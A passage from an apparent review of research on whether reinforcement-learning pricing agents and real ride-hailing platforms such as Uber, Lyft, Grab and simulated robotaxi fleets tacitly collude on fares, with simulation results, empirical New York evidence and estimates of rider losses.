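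They also contrast this result with the traditional view that collusion requires patient sellers, but a small price increase requires very little patience. Without network effects, the competitive price in their market is 1.60 and the joint-profit price is 2.37. By the threshold formula for tacit collusion, sellers with a discount factor of 0.05 can sustain a shared price of about 1.70 by threatening to return permanently to 1.60. That gives an index of 0.23, not far below the simulated result. Choosing at random from the agents' range of prices would give an index of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so the agents ended up less collusive than they started.

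To examine what the agents had learned, Chica and colleagues ran 500 more simulations for each of three versions of the market:

| | No network effects | Users gain from their own group | Users gain from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion index | 0.297 | 0.305 | 0.275 |
| Runs that ended in constant prices | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| Situations with a price at or next to the best reply | 29% | 41% | 50% |
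| Runs that returned to the old pattern after a forced cut | 90% | 91% | 93% |

In most runs, prices kept cycling, and in the examples shown they moved between the competitive price and higher levels. The high rate of recovery after a forced price cut is weaker evidence of tacit collusion than it appears, because prices could recover without any punishment of the platform that made the cut. Chica and colleagues checked whether prices returned to their old pattern, but not whether that platform lost money.

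Strong network effects raised the index sharply. It exceeded 0.7 when both parameters for users' gains from their own group were 2, and also when both parameters for gains from the other group were 2. Chica and colleagues conclude that learning platforms can exploit network effects. However, a higher index does not by itself show that users paid more, because network effects also change the competitive benchmark. Each new user makes a platform more attractive to others, so platforms have more reason to compete for each one.

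The index also depended on the quality of the outside option. It was at least 0.55 when that option was poor and around 0.3 when it was good. Better public transport could therefore limit what platforms charge, although the model does not include a specific transport system. Threats of a return to competition are unlikely to have caused the highest values, because without network effects they can sustain an index of at most about 0.25 at this discount factor, however poor the outside option. Harsher punishments could sustain a somewhat higher index, but imperfect learning is plausibly part of the explanation.

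Chica and colleagues also found a high index when users' tastes hardly differed. This is largely the same result in another form, because their demand formula depends only on the ratios between prices, network effects, the outside option and the spread of tastes. Reducing the spread of tastes from 1 to 0.2 is equivalent to making every network effect five times as strong and moving the outside option from −2 to −10.

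Chica and colleagues expect an index near 0.3 for ride-hailing. They base this on simulations in which one group gains strongly from the other and users lose from crowding within their own group, as riders do when they compete for cars. But the second group gains nothing from the first in those simulations, while drivers clearly gain from having more riders. The index rose sharply in the simulations where both groups gained from each other, so the estimate may be too low.

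### Two robotaxi fleets in three cities

In *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained two robotaxi operators on taxi data from San Francisco, Washington and southern Manhattan. The operators use A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method in which one neural network chooses prices and car positions while another estimates future profit.

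The simulation covers one evening hour in steps of three minutes. Each step has three parts:

1. Each operator sets a fare multiplier for every region and decides how to spread its idle cars. The *fare multiplier* is the simulated fare divided by the historical fare for the same trip, and it can be at most 2.
2. Riders choose one of the operators or another form of transport by logit demand, based on the fare, the travel time and their wage. At historical fares, about half of potential riders choose a robotaxi.
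3. Cars pick up waiting riders, and some idle cars drive to other regions. Riders leave if no car comes within six minutes.

Training took 150,000 episodes, equal to more than 400 years of evenings. Toft and colleagues then tested each trained pair ten times and compared it with a single operator that had the same total number of cars.

Each entry in the table gives the result for one operator, then for two. Fares and waits for two operators are simple averages, and trips, unserved requests and profits are totals for the hour.

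| City and decisions left to the agents | Fare multiplier | Trips served | Wait in minutes | Unserved requests | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, fares and positions | 0.88 → 0.66 | 1,274 → 1,379 | 1.57 → 1.90 | 412 → 775 | $12,286 → $10,415 |
| Washington, fares and positions | 1.02 → 0.90 | 3,860 → 4,414 | 0.64 → 1.72 | 269 → 1,268 | $16,816 → $13,461 |
| Manhattan, fares and positions | 1.02 → 0.96 | 3,528 → 3,561 | 1.71 → 2.05 | 892 → 1,670 | $18,504 → $17,481 |
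| San Francisco, fares only | 0.75 → 0.72 | 817 → 866 | 1.49 → 1.63 | 482 → 654 | $8,629 → $8,919 |
| Washington, fares only | 1.20 → 0.98 | 2,310 → 2,893 | 1.25 → 1.75 | 666 → 2,098 | $13,972 → $12,821 |
| Manhattan, fares only | 1.07 → 0.95 | 2,778 → 3,338 | 1.48 → 1.48 | 812 → 974 | $17,004 → $18,632 |

Two operators charged lower fares than a single operator in every case. The largest drop was 27%, for the cheaper of the two operators in San Francisco when the agents chose both fares and car positions. The same comparison in Manhattan gives a drop of only 6%.

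In Washington, competition reduced profit by 20% when the agents controlled both fares and positions. Toft and colleagues report a 7.1% reduction because they compare the most profitable setup with one operator to the most profitable setup with two. Fares in that two-operator setup were fixed at historical levels, so the 7.1% does not measure the effect of price competition.

With two operators instead of one, riders got lower fares but somewhat longer waits in most cases, and many more requests went unserved. In San Francisco, two operators that chose both fares and positions served 64% of requests, compared with 76% for one operator. The longer waits and unserved requests would partly offset riders' gains from lower fares.

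The longer waits in the table seem to come mainly from low fares, which attract more riders than the cars can serve. Toft and colleagues attribute them instead to fragmented fleets, since two operators do not pool their idle cars, but the simulations with fixed fares give this explanation little support. When two operators controlled only where their cars waited, average waits stayed at 0.85 minutes in San Francisco and fell slightly in the other two cities. Their combined profit was at most about 2% lower than one operator's.

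However, the model may understate the harm from splitting a fleet. It divides each city into 10 to 18 regions, each with a single pickup station, so it leaves out the drive to a rider within a region. Riders in the model also don't consider expected waits when choosing between operators, so an operator with long queues loses riders who give up waiting but doesn't deter new ones.

### Lower fares are not necessarily competitive fares

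A fare below the monopoly level can still be far above the competitive one. In the market with a joint-profit price of 1.925, two sellers that charged 12% less would have a collusion index of about 0.7. Toft and colleagues did not calculate a competitive fare for any of their cities, so a collusion index cannot be calculated from their results. They leave collusion and its effect on consumers to future work.

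Toft and colleagues' single operator is not a reliable benchmark for full collusion either. In Manhattan, two operators that controlled only fares earned 10% more in total than one operator did under the same conditions. Toft and colleagues suggest that competitive prices attracted extra demand. But they calibrated total demand to be the same at historical fares with one operator or two, so a single owner of all the cars could have charged the same lower fares and earned about as much. The single operator had therefore not found its most profitable fare.

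The experiments with larger fleets give better evidence of competition. Toft and colleagues varied the number of cars in Manhattan and divided them equally between two operators that set both fares and positions. They compared the outcome with a simple rule that kept fares at historical levels and never moved idle cars:

| Total cars | Average fare multiplier | Trips served | Profit of learning operators | Profit under the simple rule |
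|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1.04 | 2,564 | $14,171 | $12,271 |
| 650 | 0.96 | 3,561 | $17,481 | $16,048 |
| 850 | 0.88 | 4,539 | $19,513 | $18,684 |
| 1,050 | 0.79 | 5,513 | $20,373 | $20,668 |
| 1,250 | 0.71 | 6,440 | $20,306 | $21,955 |

With 1,250 cars, the operators would have earned 8% more if both had charged historical fares and left their idle cars where they were, so operators maximizing joint profit would not have chosen a multiplier of 0.71. Competition explains that multiplier well, because an operator with many idle cars gains riders by undercutting its rival. With only 450 cars, an operator gains little by attracting riders whom neither fleet can serve.

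This result complicates comparisons of fares between cities, because a city with fewer robotaxis relative to demand can have higher fares without any collusion. A company could also raise fares by putting fewer cars on the road, but the agents could not learn to do this because fleet size was fixed within each simulation.

Dividing the cars unequally weakened price competition. When one operator had 65 cars and the other had 585, the small operator set a multiplier of 1.10 and the large one set 0.93. Both set 0.96 when the fleets were equal. The small operator earned about $36 per car and the large one about $24. A small fleet can charge high fares because it needs only a few willing riders to keep its cars busy. It also has too few cars to take many riders from the larger operator or retaliate strongly against it.

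### When operators cannot see each other's fares

In the standard version, each robotaxi operator sees the other's fares from the previous step but not its demand or the location of its cars. Toft and colleagues also trained operators in Manhattan that could not see the rival's fares. Fare multipliers stayed at about 0.95 to 0.96, and combined profit was 1–2% higher than when operators could see those fares, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

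Hiding the rival's prices had a much larger effect on sellers run by language models, roughly halving the price increase. The smaller effect on robotaxis is some evidence that threats of quick retaliation were not keeping fares high, although operators could still infer a rival's price cut from a drop in their own requests.

The length of the simulated evening also limits what the operators can learn. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) points out that a threat to punish a price cut is credible only while enough time remains for the punishment to outweigh the gain. A robotaxi operator that cuts its fares in the last few minutes of a one-hour episode leaves its rival too little time to punish it in that episode. The paper notes that agents may still learn to collude over many episodes against the same opponent. Real operators compete again the next evening,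 but an agent that treats each evening as separate has little reason to protect later profits.

The fare patterns in Manhattan look more like competition than a division of territory. At the start of the hour, one operator that controlled only its fares charged slightly less than its rival in four busy regions, and the rival charged slightly less in the other eight. These gaps were small enough that neither operator had withdrawn from the other's regions. Fares varied much more between regions than between operators, by up to 83%, and were highest in the busy north. In a separate test with regional wages from $10 to $30 an hour, both operators moved cars toward richer areas and raised fares. High fares in one district can therefore reflect what its residents are willing to pay.

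### Congestion and the speed of learning

Zai and Berry (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion*, studied sellers whose customers share a crowded resource. Their model is meant for markets such as cloud computing, but two robotaxi fleets on the same busy roads would face a similar problem. Customers consider the price plus the cost of congestion, which grows with the total number of customers. Congestion affects both sellers' customers equally, so customers all choose the cheaper seller. Waiting for a ride is different because each platform has its own queue.

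The sellers use deep Q-networks and choose from ten prices between 0.05 and 0.95. With two sellers, there are two competitive equilibria, one where both charge 0.05 and one where both charge 0.15. If both charge 0.15, a seller that cuts its price to 0.05 roughly doubles its customers but earns only a third as much from each, so its profit falls. With three sellers, the same cut more than triples the seller's customers, because slightly more people buy at the lower price. The cut then raises its profit, so 0.05 is the only equilibrium.

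Zai and Berry found these outcomes when the agents reduced their random experiments slowly. Two sellers settled at 0.15 and three at 0.05. When two sellers stopped experimenting much sooner, they settled at about 0.35, well above either equilibrium. The slow schedule multiplied the rate of experimentation by 0.99 at each step and the fast one by 0.9, so after 100 steps more than a third of the original rate remains under the slow schedule and almost none under the fast one.

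Zai and Berry suggest that the sellers charging 0.35 were learning to collude. But the sellers may instead have stopped experimenting too soon to learn that a price cut would be profitable. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), the bound on high prices that arise without punishment for price cuts rises as Q-learning sellers experiment less. Zai and Berry did not force either seller to cut its price, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

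Agents with no memory of past prices always settled at 0.15 in the two-seller market. Agents with longer memories sometimes charged more, but stayed well below the price that maximizes joint revenue. This pattern fits tacit collusion better but doesn't prove it, because agents with longer memories also have less experience of each situation.

### Comparing the causes

None of the ride simulations combines a full competitive benchmark with a test of whether price cuts lose money:

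| Study | Can agents see rivals' prices? | Competitive benchmark | Forced change in price or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koirala and Laine | No | In theory, for fast-moving drivers | None |
| Chica and colleagues | Yes | Calculated | Checked recovery, not lost profit |
| Toft and colleagues | Tested with and without | None | None |
| Zai and Berry | Yes, if they have memory | Calculated | None |

How quickly customers or workers respond has the clearest effect. Companies could profit by outbidding a rival for drivers when drivers switched quickly, and by undercutting a rival's fares when robotaxi fleets were large. When drivers switched slowly or cars were scarce, a company gained much less from competing, at least in the short run, so low pay or high fares can persist without threats of retaliation.

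Seeing competitors' prices seems to matter less in these markets. Pay fell to its minimum even though the PPO platforms could not see each other's pay, and robotaxi fares hardly changed when the operators could no longer see each other's fares. But no study varied price visibility together with patience. Ride-hailing companies plan years ahead, so simulations with a discount factor of 0.05 or a one-hour horizon probably understate the scope for tacit collusion.

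Researchers could calculate the missing competitive fare for driverless fleets. In *Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*, Turan and Alizadeh (2020) worked out the most profitable strategies for one operator and for two competing ones. They proved that the two competitors must charge the same fares in equilibrium, and they found limits on how much fares, trips, profits and consumer surplus can differ between monopoly and duopoly. They applied their model to travel data from Manhattan. *Pricing in Ride-sharing Markets* (2023) also models competition between platforms across several locations. A similar calculation for the fleets of Toft and colleagues would need to include the same limited number of cars, because fares that look collusive for a large fleet may be competitive for a small one.

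## Measurements from real ride-hailing markets

Researchers can observe what riders pay on real ride-hailing platforms, but they must estimate costs and how riders would respond to other fares. Most of the evidence comes from New York, where a public agency publishes a record of every trip. Uber and Lyft are the only large platforms left there. Across the United States they control about 95% of ride-hailing, according to Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026).

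### Two platforms in New York

*Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* (Rosaia, *Econometrica*, 2025) estimates a model of competition between two ride-hailing platforms in New York. The data, which Rosaia's 2024 draft describes in detail, cover mid-May to mid-July 2019. Whenever a rider opens the app, it requests a fare and a waiting time from the platform's server. Rosaia sent such requests every few seconds from a dense grid of points, recording fares, waiting times, drivers' pay and the movements of idle cars in an area with about 75% of the city's ride-hailing trips.

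One platform had three times as many trips as the other, but their average fares were nearly the same, at $19.40 on the larger platform and $19.50 on the smaller one. Drivers received about $12.50 on both. Riders waited 3.4 minutes on the larger platform and 3.7 minutes on the smaller one.

Half of all drivers worked for both platforms in July 2019, but Rosaia matched the routes of idle cars and found that drivers were available on both apps for less than 5% of their idle time. Drivers could therefore switch platforms, but not instantly. This matters because Koirala and Laine's simulated platforms paid much less when drivers switched slowly.

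In Rosaia's model, each platform sets fares and drivers' pay for every pair of areas and every hour of the week. Riders choose between the platforms and other transport according to a version of logit demand. Drivers decide when to work, for which platform and where to wait.

Rosaia assumes that the platforms set their prices separately and estimates how strongly each pursues profit, on a scale from 0 (the platform maximizes its own gain plus its riders') to 1 (it maximizes profit alone). In the 2024 draft, the estimates are 0.22 for the larger platform and 0.31 for the smaller one, so both charged less than the most profitable fare.

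### How riders respond to higher fares

This conclusion depends on how many riders a platform loses when it charges more. Rosaia used hourly changes in relative fares and waits to estimate how riders divide between the platforms. The draft also uses an estimate from earlier research that a 1% fare increase on both platforms at once reduces trips by 0.6%. An experiment with discounts in five Latin American cities and a study of Uber's surge pricing in New York both produced similar estimates.

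For an average trip of 16 minutes, the draft's estimates imply roughly the following effects of a 10% fare increase:

| Who raises fares | Who loses trips | Trips lost |
|---|---|---|
| The larger platform alone | The larger platform | 7% |
| The smaller platform alone | The smaller platform | 9% |
| Both | Both together | 6% |

If both platforms charged 10% more and lost 6% of their trips, their revenue would rise by about 3% and they would have fewer drivers to pay, so their fares were below the level that would maximize their joint profit. Either platform could also have gained by raising its fares alone. By these estimates, fares in 2019 were below even the competitive price, and the platforms were not colluding successfully against riders.

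The estimates capture only riders' quick reactions. A rider who finds today's fare too high may still pay it, then delete the app or buy a car months later. If these delayed losses are large, 2019 fares may have been close to the most profitable level. A platform may also hold fares down to win new riders or to avoid regulation.

*Ride-Hailing Fares and Demand Interactions*, by Paithankar, Kockelman and Gurumurthy, analyzes 9.9 million New York trips from September 2024. It reports that an extra $1 per mile reduces demand by 5.8% at Uber and by 64% at Lyft. But the equation behind these figures explains the total number of trips on both platforms combined, so the figures do not measure demand on each one. Lyft had only 28% of the trips, so the total could not have fallen by 64% even if every Lyft rider had stayed at home.

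The researchers used weather to separate cause from effect. Rain changes how many people want a ride, so it is better suited to measuring how fares respond to demand than how demand responds to fares. Measuring the latter requires something that changes fares without also changing the number of people who want a ride. In the analysis of how fares respond to demand, a one-standard-deviation rise in demand increased Uber's fares per mile by 9% and Lyft's by 2.2%.

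Taxes on ride-hailing provide another kind of evidence, since they raise both platforms' costs at once. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, cites two studies in which passengers, not drivers, bore most of the tax. Riders reacted least in neighbourhoods with poor public transport and few cars. Competition from public transport therefore restrains fares much more in some neighbourhoods than in others.

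### A simulated merger

Rosaia used the model to simulate a merger of the two platforms. A single owner would pool all the drivers, which reduces empty driving, but it would no longer risk losing riders to a rival. In the published results, fares rise by 4%, riders lose $77 million of consumer surplus a year, and traffic from ride-hailing cars falls by 8%. The loss is about 2% of riders' total surplus, which is estimated in the draft at $4.1 billion a year.

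The simulated merger does not isolate the effect of collusion, because the merged company pools its drivers and colluding platforms would not. Rosaia also simulated two platforms that share all idle drivers but still compete on price, and riders gained $63 million a year. This simulation differs from the merger mainly in that two companies set fares instead of one, so joint price-setting alone costs riders about $140 million a year in the model.

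That figure assumes that the single owner puts the same modest weight on profit as the larger platform does. In the draft, fares rise further after a merger if the owner puts more weight on profit. The merger raises total welfare under the estimated behaviour, but reduces it by $295 million a year if the owner maximizes profit alone.

### Few riders compare fares

Rosaia assumes riders choose between two fares, but many look at only one. *Leaving Money on the Dashboard* (Fossett, Luca and Xu, 2025) measured how much the two apps' fares differ and how often riders compare them.

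For one week in February 2025, their software requested fares from Uber and Lyft for the same trips in New York, using one phone and new accounts. They chose the trips to match the times and places of real ones and alternated at random which app they asked first. After removing trips for which the apps had interpreted an address differently, they had 2,238 pairs of fares:

| Trip length in miles | Average Uber fare | Average Lyft fare | Average gap | Gap as a share of the fare |
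|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–1.2 | $12.19 | $11.91 | $1.83 | 15% |
| 1.2–2.0 | $16.30 | $16.90 | $2.04 | 12% |
| 2.0–3.1 | $21.50 | $20.40 | $2.77 | 13% |
| 3.1–5.6 | $28.88 | $27.59 | $4.25 | 15% |
| 5.6–32.9 | $44.97 | $45.48 | $6.74 | 15% |
| All trips | $24.76 | $24.45 | $3.53 | 14% |

The two apps' average fares were only 31 cents apart, but their fares for the same trip differed by more than $1 three quarters of the time. Neither app was reliably cheaper. The more expensive app tended to have a slightly longer wait, so shorter waits did not explain the higher fares.

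Fossett and colleagues measured how often people check both Uber and Lyft, using records of app use on 4,016 mobile devices from September to November 2023. On days when someone opened at least one of the apps, they opened both only 16.1% of the time. This figure may overstate how often people compare the apps, because some people use Uber for one trip and Lyft for another on the same day. The records do not show who booked a ride.

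Checking a second app takes about a minute. Fossett and colleagues calculate that riders who value their time at $28.80 an hour, a figure based on three earlier studies, should compare fares 97% of the time. Riders would have to value their time at $209 an hour, or take more than seven minutes per check, to justify comparing as rarely as they do. Habit and small annoyances in using the apps seem to be more likely explanations.

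New Yorkers could have saved about $300 million in 2024, nearly 6% of what they spent on rides, by always checking both Uber and Lyft. This calculation holds fares fixed, so it leaves out any fare cuts that more comparison would have brought. It also ignores discounts, which Uber offered the researchers' new account on 90% of trips, usually at about 30%, while Lyft offered none.

### High fares without collusion

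Platforms compete less when riders rarely compare fares, even if neither platform considers the other's future behaviour. Suppose 100 people each want a ride and will pay up to $30 for it, and each ride costs a platform $14 to provide. If all 100 compare fares, the two platforms undercut each other until the fare is $14.

Now suppose that only 16 of them compare fares, while each platform has 42 riders who never open the other app. A platform can always earn $672 by charging $30 and serving only its own 42 riders. It will not charge less than $25.59, because it would then earn less than $672 even if it won all 16 riders who compare. No fixed pair of fares is stable, because each platform gains by slightly undercutting the other until fares are so low that returning to $30 is more profitable. In equilibrium, both platforms vary their fares unpredictably between $25.59 and $30, and riders pay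 $27.44 on average.

If the platforms colluded at $30, each would earn $800. They already earn 84% of that when they compete, without threats or any failure to learn. The example overstates the effect because real riders who use only one app can still take the bus, but it shows how competition can produce both high fares and persistent gaps between the apps.

Collusion is no easier to sustain here when riders rarely compare prices. A platform that slightly undercuts the $30 price earns $928 once, then $672 per period in the price war that follows. The required discount factor is (928 − 800)/(928 − 672), or one half, the same as when everybody compares. But collusion adds only $128 per period to each platform's profit, compared with $800 if everybody compares, so platforms have little need to collude when riders rarely compare.

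Rosaia's estimates also imply that few riders would switch platforms for a lower fare. At average values, the smaller platform would have raised its share of trips only from 25% to about 29% by charging $3.53 less than the larger one. Showing both fares on one screen would make switching easier, but Fossett and colleagues point out that Uber's terms for outside developers forbid using its data to offer price comparisons.

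### Singapore after Uber left

In March 2018 Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab, its largest rival in the region, for a 27.5% stake in Grab. Six months later the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) ruled in *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018) that the sale had substantially reduced competition in ride-hailing.

Grab had more than 80% of the market after the merger, and CCCS found that its effective fares had risen by 10–15%. The Edge Singapore reported that Grab said it had not raised its fares. Both statements could be true if Grab left its standard fares alone and cut promotions, because "effective fares" normally means what riders pay after promotions. CCCS fined the two companies about S$13 million in total.

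CCCS examined internal documents and concluded that Uber would have stayed in Singapore without the sale, according to Top Gear Malaysia's *Singapore’s competition watchdog strikes*. This matters because the merger would provide little evidence about competition if Uber had been about to leave anyway.

The increase suggests that Uber and Grab had been competing before the sale. If they had already been charging the fare that maximized their joint profit, Grab would have had no obvious reason to charge more once Uber was gone. The increase was also about three times the 4% that Rosaia simulated for New York, possibly because the two companies had been spending heavily on discounts to win the market and Grab no longer needed to. Part of the 10–15% would then reflect the end of an unsustainable price war rather than the gap between ordinary competition and monopoly.

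### Different fares for the same ride

Two people requesting the same ride on the same app can also get different fares. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports, a US consumer organization, asked 174 volunteers to check fares on 30 routes in 17 states, half of them on Uber and half on Lyft. Volunteers on the same route generally checked within six minutes of each other. The lowest and highest groups of fares on a route differed by a median of 42.4%. This range is wider than the 14% average gap between two apps in New York, as expected when comparing fares across dozens of riders.

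Consumer Reports first published a figure of 49.8%. Uber then pointed out three mistakes by volunteers, one of whom had checked the price of rides booked in advance, which usually cost more. After correcting the data, Consumer Reports also raised the share of discounts it considers fake from 10.8% to 12.4%. In these cases, a rider saw a higher fare crossed out, but others saw about the same final fare with no discount.

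On one Atlanta route, 37 volunteers checked Lyft within the same minute. Before discounts, most of their fares were about $12.93 or $14.99. After discounts, fares ranged from $2.28 to $14.99, so much of the variation came from promotions.

Uber and Lyft deny that they personalize base fares or advertise fake discounts. They say that fares change from second to second with driver supply, demand and traffic, and Lyft added that dozens of people checking the same route may have raised its price. Both companies acknowledge using personal data to decide who gets a promotion. Consumer Reports does not dispute the denial about base fares but doubts that market conditions alone explain the fare differences. It could not observe driver supply or the companies' estimates of arrival times, so its test cannot establish the cause.

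Even deliberate personalization would not be evidence of collusion, which concerns how Uber's fares depend on Lyft's. A company with no rival can charge riders different fares, and each route in the main test involved only one of the two apps.

Platforms can also compete through targeted discounts, using them to win back riders who have switched to a rival. Private discounts make tacit collusion harder, since a rival cannot easily see them and respond. They have become more common. In an analysis of about 20 million rides cited by Consumer Reports, the economist Mark Tremblay found that the share of rides with advertised discounts rose from 1.9% in 2023 to 21% in 2025 at Lyft, and from 8.5% to 12% at Uber.

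### What personalized fares do to riders

Buchholz, Doval and colleagues estimated the effects of personalized fares with data from Liftago, a platform in Prague on which taxi drivers bid for each trip. The data covered 1.9 million requests from 114,000 riders between 2016 and 2018. Because the same riders appeared many times, the researchers could estimate how each one weighed price against waiting. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarizes their results.

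They then simulated two changes. In the first, the platform replaces the auction with its own fare, which is the same for every rider who wants the same trip. In the second, it adjusts that fare to each rider's sensitivity to price and waiting.

| | From auction to a uniform fare | From a uniform to a personalized fare |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | Falls by about a third | Falls by 2–3% |
| Platform's profit | Nearly triples | Rises by about 8% |
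| Drivers' profit | Falls by about 75% | Rises by more than 13% |

Most of the harm to riders comes from giving the platform control over fares. Personalization adds little to the average loss, but it shifts a great deal of surplus among riders. About 62.5% of riders gain from it, and the surplus of those most sensitive to price and waiting nearly triples, while those least sensitive to either lose about half of theirs.

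These simulations include only one platform and assume that drivers do not leave when their pay falls. The Prague data cannot show whether two platforms with personalized fares would compete for the riders most willing to switch or each overcharge the riders who never compare fares.

### Robotaxi fares

Hall cites a 2025 comparison by the fare-comparison company Obi, in which Waymo's rides cost 31–41% more than similar human-driven rides with Uber or Lyft. At the time, Waymo operated in four cities and provided about 250,000 rides a week. It planned to reach 17 cities by the end of 2026.

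A higher fare does not suggest that Waymo was colluding. Some riders will pay more for a car without a driver, and they do not have to tip. If a robotaxi costs 31% more than an Uber ride, a 15% tip on the Uber ride reduces the difference to 14%. Waymo also had few cars relative to demand, and Toft and colleagues' simulated fleets charged more when cars were scarce. Scarcity would be a weaker explanation if the premium persisted after several operators had large fleets with many idle cars.

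### Tests for collusion between platforms

No published study appears to have shown algorithmic collusion between ride-hailing or robotaxi platforms. The most suggestive facts are the increases in profits since Rosaia's data ended. Consumer Reports notes that Uber's annual profit from rides rose from almost $2.1 billion in 2019 to nearly $7.9 billion in 2025, while Lyft went from a loss of $679 million to a profit of $529 million. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that Uber's share of each fare rose from 32% in 2022 to 42% by the end of 2024.

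Profits could rise because the two companies were colluding, but also because they were providing more trips, had stopped spending money to gain riders, or had learned which riders never compare prices. The companies say they keep far less of each fare than outsiders calculate, mainly because they subtract the cost of insuring drivers and passengers.

Calder-Wang and Kim faced a similar problem with rents, and tested whether joint or separate profit maximization better explained the rents they observed. Rosaia's model includes many of the things such a test needs, such as rider demand and drivers' costs. But its estimate of how much weight the platforms put on profit assumes that they set prices separately. Two platforms that set fares jointly and put less weight on profit could produce the same average markups, so a test would need further evidence, such as how fares changed when a competitor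 entered or left.

Researchers could also check whether, when one platform cuts its fares on a route, the other's reaction makes the cut unprofitable. Rosaia recorded both platforms' fares every few seconds but averaged them by the hour, which would hide a price war lasting only a few minutes.

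## How much riders would lose if fares were collusive

There is no proven case of collusion between ride platforms, so estimates of what it would cost riders have to come from models. The simplest compare the fares of a single firm with those of two competing firms. The gap shows roughly what riders would lose if the two firms stopped competing.

### One robotaxi firm or two

In the model of Turan and Alizadeh, each rider values a ride with either firm at between zero and some maximum $V$. Part of that value is common to both firms, because the rider needs to get somewhere, and part reflects a preference for one firm. The weight of the common part is $\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1. When $\sigma = 1$, riders take the cheaper firm. A ride costs a firm $c$, including electricity and empty driving, and each firm can run as many cars as it likes.

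The most profitable fare for a single firm is

$$p_{\text{one}}=\frac{(1+\sigma)V+2c}{4}$$

Two competing firms both charge

$$p_{\text{two}}=\frac{(5-3\sigma)V+2c-\sqrt{2(\sigma V-c)^2+2(V-c)^2+11(1-\sigma)^2V^2}}{4}$$

except when costs are very low, where a different formula applies.

Suppose the maximum value is $50, the common part has a weight of 0.8, and a ride costs $5 to provide. A single firm charges (90 + 10)/4, or $25. With two firms, the square root is about 87.2, so the fare is (130 + 10 − 87.2)/4, or about $13.20.

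Turan and Alizadeh prove that two firms never charge more than one firm would, and that consumer surplus is between 1 and 16 times as high with two firms. The proof requires a weight of at least 0.6 and a limit on costs, which rises from 15% of the maximum value at a weight of 0.6 to 50% at a weight of 1. They estimate that a 15-mile trip in an electric car costs about $4.70, even if the car returns empty, which is well below the strictest limit of $7.50.

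The range from 1 to 16 is wide because it allows costs to differ between the two cases. The factor of 16 comes from comparing one firm whose rides cost half the maximum value with two firms whose rides cost nothing. If costs are the same in both cases and riders always take the cheaper firm, the factor is exactly 4.

Turan and Alizadeh's Manhattan example uses taxi trips from one afternoon in May 2019. At a weight of 0.6, adding a second firm lowered average fares by 20% and doubled consumer surplus. At 0.8, it lowered fares by 58% and nearly tripled surplus.

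A single firm is not quite the same as two colluding firms, however. In the Manhattan example with a weight of 0.6, the two competing firms together earned 14% more than the single firm, because each attracted some riders who did not much like the other. Colluding firms would keep both services running and choose the shared fare that maximizes their joint profit. With a maximum value of $50 and a cost of $5, the same demand model gives these results:

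| Weight of the common part | Fare, two competing firms | Fare, one firm | Fare, two colluding firms | Consumer surplus lost to collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $18.62 | $22.50 | $25.00 | 42% |
| 0.8 | $13.21 | $25.00 | $26.25 | 61% |
| 1 | $5.00 | $27.50 | $27.50 | 75% |

Collusion costs riders most when they care least about which firm drives them, because that is when competition would push fares closest to cost. At a weight of 0.8, 53% of potential riders would take a ride under collusion, compared with 86% under competition.

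These loss estimates are probably too high for a city with few robotaxis. The model has no limit on the number of cars, and its riders do not consider waiting times. When most cars are busy, competition lowers fares by less than in the table.

### An illustrative estimate for three cities

Toft and colleagues simulated fleets with a fixed number of cars, and the resulting fares allow an illustrative estimate of what collusion would cost riders. The estimate assumes that two colluding operators would charge what a single operator with the same total number of cars learned to charge.

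In San Francisco, the average fare multiplier was 0.655 with two operators and 0.88 with one, so collusion would raise fares by 34%. Riders who keep riding lose the whole increase on each trip. Those who stop riding lose between nothing and the whole increase, or about half of it on average. The total loss is roughly the fare increase times the average of the trip counts before and after collusion. Two operators served 1,379 trips and one served 1,274. The average of these is 96% of the first figure, so riders would lose about 33% of what they spent with two operators.

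The table gives the same calculation for all three cities, with some variations:

| Riders' loss as a share of their spending | San Francisco | Washington | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares rise to the single operator's level | 33% | 12% | 6% |
| Fares rise halfway to that level | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| Full rise, when operators control only fares | 4% | 21% | 12% |
| Full rise, with fares estimated from profits | 22% | 17% | 4% |

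The main estimate, in the top row, uses runs in which the operators controlled both fares and the positions of idle cars. When they controlled only fares, riders in San Francisco went from losing the most to losing the least. The ranking of the cities is therefore unreliable.

The fare multipliers do not seem to reflect what riders paid, and the bottom row corrects for this. In San Francisco, a single operator that controlled only fares had an average multiplier of 0.75 and received 1,299 requests. A single operator that also positioned its cars had a higher multiplier, 0.88, but received 1,686 requests. Riders in the simulation ignore waits when they choose, so requests should fall when fares rise. The averages probably give too much weight to regions with few trips.

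Profits provide another way to estimate fares. In San Francisco, profit per trip before repositioning costs was $10.16 with one operator and $7.95 with two. If driving a passenger costs as much as an average repositioning trip, about $1.69, the fare was $11.85 with one operator and $9.64 with two. The fare with one operator is then 23% higher, rather than 34%.

The estimates have several other limits:

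- **Scarce cars.** Higher fares would discourage some requests, leaving the remaining riders more likely to get a car. The calculation leaves out this benefit.
- **Uncertain benchmarks.** The two operators' fares may already have been above the competitive level, and the single operator did not always find its most profitable fare.
- **One hour.** The simulation covers 7 to 8 p.m., so nobody should multiply the losses up to a whole year.
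- **Fixed fleets.** The calculation leaves out deliberate shortages, although *Pricing in Ride-sharing Markets* notes that a company may keep cars parked on purpose to raise fares.

Unequal fleets would change the estimate too. In the numerical examples of *Pricing in Ride-sharing Markets*, a smaller operator sometimes stopped serving some routes, which left its rival with a local monopoly. Collusion would cost riders less on those routes because they already pay a monopoly fare.

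The same loss looks smaller as a share of spending than as a share of consumer surplus. In the two-seller market with a joint-profit price of 1.925, buyers lose 28% of what they spend under full collusion, or 54% of their surplus. For comparison, Hall cites an estimate that surge pricing increases riders' surplus by 3.57% of gross revenue, which is smaller than all the estimated losses from a full fare rise.

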